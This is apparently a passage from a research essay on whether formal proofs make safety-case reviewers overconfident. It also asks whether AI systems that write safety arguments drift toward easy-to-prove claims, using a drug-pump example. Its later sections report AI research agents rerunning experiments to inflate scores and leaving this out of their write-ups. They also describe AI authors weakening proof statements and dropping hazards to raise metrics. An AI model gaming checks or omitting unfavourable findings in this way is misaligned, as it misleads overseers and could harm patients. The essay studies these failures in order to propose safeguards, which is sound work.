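In the closest experiment, Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people to judge whether formal specifications for a simple game of capture the flag were valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied the specification would win. For each of 30 cases, participants chose one of three answers: valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy the specification, or invalid because some plan that satisfied it would lose. The average score was 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

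The errors were mostly in the dangerous direction. People were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan, when they needed to check every plan the specification allowed. A reviewer of the pump could make the same mistake by approving the limiter's formal statement after imagining an ordinary hour of treatment, without considering a full dose just before nine o'clock and another just after.

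The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve anyone's accuracy, although people preferred it. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone except their own authors.

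These results only partly support the worry about overconfidence. The task was new to everyone, the game was artificial, and a mistake cost a participant less than a dollar. More importantly, no group judged an informal argument for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether formality caused the errors or whether people approve any argument too easily.

Students who used machine-checked feedback behaved more sensibly. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) observed 23 students using a system that translates each step of a proof into Lean and marks the step green if Lean verifies it. Doubtful students did not immediately become more confident when a whole proof was marked green, but they did after checking that the system had understood each step as they meant it. However, students paid less attention to green steps than to those with error messages, and often left this checking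 until they were ready to submit. One student who read the comments in the Lean code discovered that a green step was true only because the equation reduced to 0 = 0. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) found that, among students who used ChatGPT with a program verifier, seven trusted ChatGPT and seven did not. Their trust may not have matched how well they did.

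People without technical training may extend a proof to things it does not cover. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) showed ten people a password manager with a green icon beside the features that were supposed to be formally verified. Six correctly identified those features, but three thought the whole product was verified. One of the three said this was because the icon appeared in several places. The hospital should worry about this mistake, because a reader could take "proved" beside claim A to apply to the whole pump. The study can't show how common the mistake is, since it had only ten participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts.

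In a separate survey of 200 people, 86.5% told Carreira and colleagues that they would be more willing to use a password manager if it were "mathematically correct". But 76.5% said the same about certification by a "Password Manager Security Group", which the researchers had made up. People seem to like reassuring descriptions in general, so the survey is weak evidence that mathematics has a special appeal.

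### The nonsense math effect

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) tested whether adding a meaningless equation to an abstract changes how people rate the research. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each read the abstracts of two real papers, one about how islanders share food and one about how a criminal record affects job applications. One of the two abstracts, chosen at random, ended with an extra sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation made no sense in either abstract. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

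| Field of degree | People | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 |

The gains in the humanities, social science and "other" groups were statistically significant, while those in the first two rows could be due to chance. The effect was at least as strong among experienced readers, who had read more than 100 research reports, as among those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson thinks people who lack mathematical skill find nonsense harder to recognise, but acknowledges the groups may have differed in other ways. He also cites an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts, but not to neuroscientists.

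The size of the effect probably does not carry over to safety reviews. Eriksson's participants spent about five minutes on the task for 50 cents, whereas safety reviewers may spend months and are responsible for the result. Unlike the nonsense math in the experiment, a proof of claim A should make reviewers trust claim A more. The pattern across fields is more relevant, because a hospital committee is likely to include managers and nurses as well as engineers, and the people best placed to notice underdosing may be those least able to judge what the proof covers. The medical group had only 16 people, though, so the experiment is weak evidence about doctors.

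In safety cases for advanced AI, the proved part is likely to be small. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose neural networks. The smaller the proved part, the more harm reviewers do if they extend their trust in it to the whole case.

### Does mechanical checking save expert attention?

Rushby also bases his argument for formalization on human weakness. Theorem provers had found flaws in his own arguments, and the size and variety of even tutorial safety cases unsettled him. An experienced practitioner told him of a fear that regulators without a strong safety culture would probe a few minor details and then accept almost any case. Rushby argues that if a machine checks the logic, experts can concentrate on each piece of evidence in isolation.

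Graydon disagrees with the last step, because reviewers can't always judge a premise in isolation. His example is a premise about how long a program takes to run, measured as if nothing ever interrupted it. Engineers often measure a program this way and add the delays from other tasks in a later calculation. A reviewer who saw only the premise might reject it, because other tasks do interrupt the program in a real device. The premise is harmless if the pump's argument includes the later calculation, but otherwise the limiter may respond too late when an alarm is also running. To find out whether the calculation is included, the reviewer has to trace how the formal part uses the premise.

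This objection is convincing, but reviewers can trust the checker about whether the premises imply the conclusion and still read the formal part to see what each premise is for. That would save less time than Rushby hoped. Nobody knows how much less, or whether people check formal steps badly enough to need a checker. As Graydon notes, the disagreements between Greenwell's two reviewers were about informal fallacies.

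### Review practices against overconfidence

One practice is to record every defeater and what became of it. Under the method in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, an unresolved doubt about a claim leaves that claim and every claim above it unsupported. If a nurse had recorded that underdosing might harm patients, the pump's top claim would have been unsupported however good the proof of A was. A checklist prompts reviewers to look for circular reasoning, shifting definitions and common biases. The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case shows that a systematic search for defeaters can find a weak premise, though nobody compared the search with an ordinary review. The paper leaves open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. If refuting defeaters raised confidence above that level, a team could make its case look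 stronger by recording weak doubts and refuting them.

Reviewers can also remove a premise and rerun the proof, as Rushby suggests. In the pump's argument, this would have shown that, under the original wording of claim E, the proof did not need the clinical data. Graydon objects that the method does not help when an error is a matter of degree. Removing claim C makes the proof fail, but the reviewer cannot tell from this whether a sensor error of 0.1 mg matters. No experiment has shown that the exercise improves reviewers' judgments.

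Planting flaws in a safety case would test how well reviewers find them. Rushby proposed a thought experiment in which someone slightly alters a sound safety case to make it unsound, and asked how confident anyone could be that a human reviewer would notice. A hospital could do this by, for example, changing "any 60 minutes" to "each hour" in a copy of the pump's case. If reviewers find six of ten planted flaws, they have probably missed a substantial share of the real ones too. This estimate of the reviewers' skill will be too optimistic if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones, or if reviewers search harder because they know about them. Siu and colleagues used a similar method, in which half of the specifications were invalid. It exposed errors that the experts' confidence ratings did not reveal.

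Finally, a developer can appoint challengers whose job is to find faults. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends challengers within the team, then elsewhere in the organisation, then outside it. People who build a safety case want it to succeed. Challengers have the opposite motive, which according to the paper should correct much of the resulting bias, as with opposing lawyers in court. Its main evidence is a practitioner's report that outside reviewers of a missile-defence system found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This single success does not show how often challengers miss faults.

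Greenwell's tallies give a rough idea of what a second reader adds. Excluding "wrong reasons" fallacies, which reviewer A stopped marking after the first few repeats, A found 22 fallacies and B found 11, with four in common. A therefore found 4 of B's 11, or about 36%. If A found the same share of all the fallacies, there were about 60, of which the two reviewers together found 29. This estimate assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that all fallacies were equally easy to find. Some are usually easier to find than others, so the true number could well be higher.

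Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers several specifications and asking which one is valid, rather than asking whether a single specification is valid, so that reviewers cannot approve everything. They have not tested this idea. For example, a pharmacist could look at a sample record of doses and compare two versions of the limiter's statement, one that applies to any 60-minute period and one that applies to each clock hour.

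### The missing experiments

Graydon proposed five experiments on the costs and benefits of formalization:

- Ask one group to review an argument for informal fallacies only and another to look for formal fallacies as well, then compare the time taken and count the formal fallacies people miss.
- Time volunteers as they translate an argument into logic.
- Compare how quickly and how well managers, engineers and safety assessors understand formal and informal versions.
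- Compare the errors people make when they fill in a standard argument template by hand and with a tool that checks the entries.
- Measure how formalization affects the time assessors need to judge whether evidence is sufficient, and how far they agree.

None of these would directly measure whether a proof of claim A makes reviewers less critical of claim E. To find out, researchers could give reviewers the pump's argument with the underdosing problem left in, supporting A with a proof for half of them and with thorough tests for the other half. If fewer reviewers in the proof group noticed the underdosing, the proof would have made them less careful.

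Such an experiment would need many reviewers. Suppose half of the reviewers notice the problem without the proof, and only 35% notice it with the proof. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 170 people in each group. Experienced safety reviewers are scarce, so the researchers would probably have to recruit engineering students, who might be either more impressed or less impressed by a proof than professionals are.

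## Do AI systems that write safety arguments favour what they can prove?

Before any reviewer sees a safety argument, its author has decided which claims to prove and how to word them. AI systems now do some of this writing. If developers reward an AI system for proofs that pass a checker, or keep whichever draft contains the most such proofs, its arguments may drift towards claims that are easy to prove, even if the system does not intend to deceive anyone.

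### How the drift happens

Suppose the pump's manufacturer has an AI system write the safety argument, and ranks the drafts by the share of claims that have a machine-checked proof. The argument in its usual form has one proof for five claims, or 20%. An easy way to raise the share is to split claim A into eight lemmas, which are small results on the way to a larger one:

1. The limiter never passes more than the agent requests.
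2. It never passes a negative dose.
3. It passes nothing once the sensor's reading has reached the limit.
4. Below the limit, it passes at most L − s.
5. A new pump starts with a total of zero.
6. A single request never takes the past hour's total above L.
7. The total never rises between doses.
8. No sequence of requests takes the total above L.

The argument now has twelve claims, and eight of them have proofs, so the share with proofs has risen to 67%. With the same invented numbers, the product is 0.795 for both versions, so confidence in the top claim has not changed. Lemma 8 restates claim A, lemmas 3 to 7 are steps in claim A's existing proof, and lemmas 1 and 2 are true but unnecessary. The eight lemmas also share one trusted base, so an error there could undermine all of them.

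Splitting a long proof into lemmas is good practice because it makes the proof easier to read and repair. The problem is the ranking, which gives lemma 2 as much weight as claim E.

An AI author can also end up with weaker statements without anyone choosing them. A weaker statement is never harder to prove in principle, because any proof of the stronger one also establishes it. Suppose the system writes 100 versions of the formal statement for claim A, and ten are too weak because they count by the clock hour instead of by any 60 minutes. The proof search succeeds for 90% of those ten and 30% of the other ninety, which leaves 9 wrong versions and 27 right ones with proofs. Keeping only the proved versions therefore raises the share of wrong statements from 10% to 25%. If developers then trained the system to imitate the proved versions, and repeated the process with the same success rates,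 the share would be 50% after the second round and 75% after the third.

Tolmach and Klaus describe the same incentive in software verification, where an agent rewarded for completing a proof can weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Their example is a queue shared by several processes. Before anyone can prove anything about it, someone has to choose which property to prove, such as that the program never corrupts memory or that items leave in the order they arrived. If that choice is left to an author who is rewarded for each proof, the author is likely to choose the property that is easiest to prove.

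The ranking also affects the search for hazards. An AI author that discovered the danger of underdosing would lose by reporting it, because the report would show that premise E is false and the proof would no longer establish the top claim. A human engineer ranked the same way would have the same incentive, but an AI system can try far more wordings in a day.

### AI tools for writing and assessing safety cases

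In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) described several early experiments with such tools, done with Rushby. One tool, the Synthesis Assistant, assembles an argument from a top claim, a description of the system, the available evidence, possible defeaters and a set of "theories". A theory is a reusable rule for breaking a claim into smaller ones, such as splitting "the system meets its requirements" into functional and non-functional requirements. The tool can flag evidence that the argument doesn't use. Reviewers can then focus on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system.

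The tool can also generate every argument that satisfies a given constraint and select one by cost or complexity. Selecting by cost could produce the drift without any training. As AI makes proofs cheaper, the cheapest argument will increasingly be the one with the most proofs, unless the constraint also requires good support for the other claims.

The synthesis tool needs claims in a formal language, so Bloomfield tested whether Gemini Pro could translate 285 claims from real safety cases. The model turned each claim into a subject, a verb and an object, then translated the result back into English for comparison. About 35% of the claims came back as a direct match and 52% with their meaning preserved, but 13% lost or changed their meaning. In one case, the clause "necessary to support safe operations" disappeared. Translating back can also hide an error. For example, a model might turn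 a title that implies only that someone performed a threat assessment into the claim that the assessment "is adequate". The English version would then repeat "is adequate" and look consistent. These results are from early 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

In another experiment, ChatGPT and Gemini Pro each looked for defeaters in a report on HARDENS, a research project on verified safety software for nuclear reactors. Both found many of the main risks, including faulty tools, missing requirements and wrong assumptions about hardware, and ChatGPT also listed false confidence caused by tools. But neither listed the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, only its general class. Bloomfield found the process "somewhat addictive" and warned that it can displace thinking.

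In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had an agent write whole assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. The system has sensors and a camera, and its small manufacturer has to assess it under the EU's cybersecurity rules. The agent searched the company's documents and wrote 70 cases. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86.2%) referred to a source document. Ikhwantri and colleagues say this figure measures whether readers can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct or the case valid. They treat the other 49 pieces as useful signs of gaps in the documentation.

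The gaps would no longer be useful in this way if developers rewarded the agent for a higher percentage. The agent could raise it to 100% by deleting the 49 items, which would leave the company knowing less about its product. The agent in the study had no such reward, and its instructions were to be explicit about gaps.

AI systems can also assess arguments. In the Delphi method, experts estimate a quantity separately, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* replaces the experts with a panel of language models, which estimate how likely the lowest-level claims of a safety case are to be true. It does this because outsiders can rerun the panel and read its reasoning, which is difficult with a developer's private judgment. However, a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. If none of the models' reasoning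 covers underdosing, their agreement on 0.90 for claim E is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

A third use is continuous assurance, in which software updates the safety case whenever developers change the system. This is useful because a safety case written by hand can be out of date within a week if the developer releases new models that often. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes machine-readable records that each contain a safety property, a measured value, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. When developers combine components, rules combine the corresponding records. A prototype blocked the release of systems that broke a preset policy.

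But in the examples, a measurable property can replace the one that matters. In one, a system counts as "truthful" if its data have a certificate and its search tool finds the right documents more than 90% of the time, but a language model could still misreport those documents. In another, two image classifiers score 0.8 and 0.6 for robustness against attack, and Zhao gives the pair the lower score as a conservative choice. If the scores are the shares of images each classifier gets right under attack, and both must be right, the sum-of-doubts rule guarantees only 0.4. Automation would then apply the mistaken rule to every release.

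### Evidence from research agents

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI systems favour claims they can prove when writing safety arguments. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) investigated whether there was scientific support for the enthusiasm for using language models in this field. According to Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, this NASA report cautioned against having language models draft safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) instead studied language models as reviewers of four assurance cases that experts had written by hand.

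A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give AI authors the pump's design and clinical records, reward half of them for the number of checked proofs and the other half for the verdict of a panel of clinicians, and count how often each group mentions underdosing. Until somebody does this, the best evidence comes from AI agents that do research and write up their results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a better way to train a language model. The experiment compared their methods with a recent human one they had never seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of the human method's gain at equal training time, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models then repeated nearly identical training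 runs so that a useless method would look better by chance. Transcripts show that both had recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 called its reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns at all.

Owen and Bye found that the write-ups were not directly untrue, but described each method in detail and left out that it was unhelpful, already known, or both. A safety argument with eight lemmas about the limiter and one line about hazards would mislead in much the same way. Unlike the reruns, repeating a proof search for the same statement is harmless, because a valid proof is valid however many attempts failed before it. The equivalent of the reruns would be to try many wordings of the statement and report only the one that passed.

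In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the agents behaved more honestly but still retreated to easier claims. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data.

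When AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data, and were surprised that they gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results. An agent that worked this way on the pump's safety argument might respond to the underdosing objection by restricting the top claim to harm from excessive doses, which would make every sentence in the argument defensible without making patients any safer.

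This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and the agents were not rewarded for each proof. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failures, but newer models have since surpassed both of those tested. The agents also did not retreat entirely to claims they could prove. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, a claim far broader than its evidence.

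AI agents sometimes do poorly even on the parts of research that a program could check. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and an AI judge graded them at three gates. The first gate covers integrity, such as whether the reported numbers match recorded outputs and whether the described method matches the code. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that 21 of the 135 submissions passed that gate and none passed all three. One failed criterion was enough to fail a gate, so a submission could fail the first gate without containing many false figures. Still, a reader of an AI-written safety case should check that each cited test log contains the number attributed to it.

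An AI system that chooses its own research questions is closer to an author that chooses its own claims. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports that a coding agent repeatedly chose a question and turned it into a verifiable paper. AI reviewers judged five such papers to be at or near workshop standard, but rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody compared these ratings with human ones. The topics changed with the one or two sentences that set the research area, which suggests that instructions strongly affect what an AI author decides to argue.

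Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. In the pump's argument, proving claim A is a verifiable task and searching for hazards is an open-ended one. If the gap does widen, proofs will become easier for an AI author relative to hazard searches, and it will have more reason to favour them. But the three researchers also took part in the study by Kirgis and colleagues and cite it as their first result, so their view does not independently support that study.

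### Do cheap proofs free people for the other claims?

Easier proofs could also have the opposite effect, if people spend the time they save on the claims that no proof can settle. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI takes over the proving, the hard work becomes specifying, modelling and choosing assumptions. As an example of what formalization can offer in the meantime, they cite Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalize one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes.

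This is a good reason to use AI for proofs, but people won't automatically spend the saved time on the other claims. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although their own reviewers were still rejecting the papers. People may manage their time better, but the engineer who no longer has to prove claim A cannot do a kidney specialist's work. The hospital benefits only if someone uses the money saved on proofs to pay clinicians.

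Bloomfield argues that some of the struggle to write a safety case is useful because it helps engineers understand their system. Under British nuclear regulation, the case is also a way to show that understanding. Engineers lose little if AI writes only the proof of claim A. But if it also drafts claims B to E and people merely approve them, the hospital may have a complete document even though nobody has thought hard about what could hurt a patient.

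### Remedies

The simplest protection against weakened statements is to finalize each statement before the proof search starts, as Google DeepMind did with its approved specifications for Signal. Some first attempts at a statement are wrong, so people need a way to correct them. Each correction should go back to whoever approved the original, with a record of every version and the reason for the change. This works well for claim A but doesn't help with a hazard that nobody wrote a statement about.

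Developers can remove the reward for padding by scoring only confidence in the top claim, not the number of proofs. The eight lemmas then add nothing to the score, while a better hazard search raises it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a related rule for deciding which defeaters to tackle first. The order depends on how much each one could affect confidence in the top claim and the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be upheld, and how much work it would take to resolve.

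Developers also have to stop the author from changing the top claim. Otherwise it could replace "the agent will not seriously harm patients" with "no patient receives more than the limit", and the argument would need only claims A, C and D, which would raise its product from 0.795 to 0.930. The score must also come from someone the author cannot easily influence. If a panel of language models supplies it, training could teach the author to write whatever raises the panel's estimates. Reporting underdosing would still lower a score based on confidence, so developers would have to reward the discovery of a real defeater separately. Confidence in the top claim is a better target than the number of proofs, but it is difficult to measure.

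Having people write the linking premises keeps their attention on the claims where it matters most. Clinicians could write claim E before they see the AI system's draft, so that the proofs do not shape their view of the dangers. They would also keep qualifiers that a translation might drop. But clinicians miss hazards too, and human reviewers gave claim E 0.90 in the earlier example. For a manufacturer with 70 AI-written cases, writing every premise by hand would also use up much of the time that automation saved. Such a manufacturer might have people write only the premises on which a life depends.

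Assigning a second AI system to look for defeaters takes few resources and is probably worth doing. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but mixed the serious ones with many trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike. Both papers deserved rejection, so the study cannot show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools, so an AI system that writes a safety argument should not choose its own reviewer.

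A second system has its own version of the drift. If developers reward it for the number of defeaters it finds, it can produce endless minor doubts, and Bloomfield warns that almost anything might count as a defeater. Two models with similar training data may also miss the same hazard. Bloomfield estimated from the overlap between the ChatGPT and Gemini lists that their 40 defeaters implied a total of about 70, but cautioned that the figure was not meaningful. Shared blind spots would make the true total higher than this estimate. Developers could discourage trivial doubts by rewarding the second system only for those that clinicians uphold, but the clinicians would have to read them all first.
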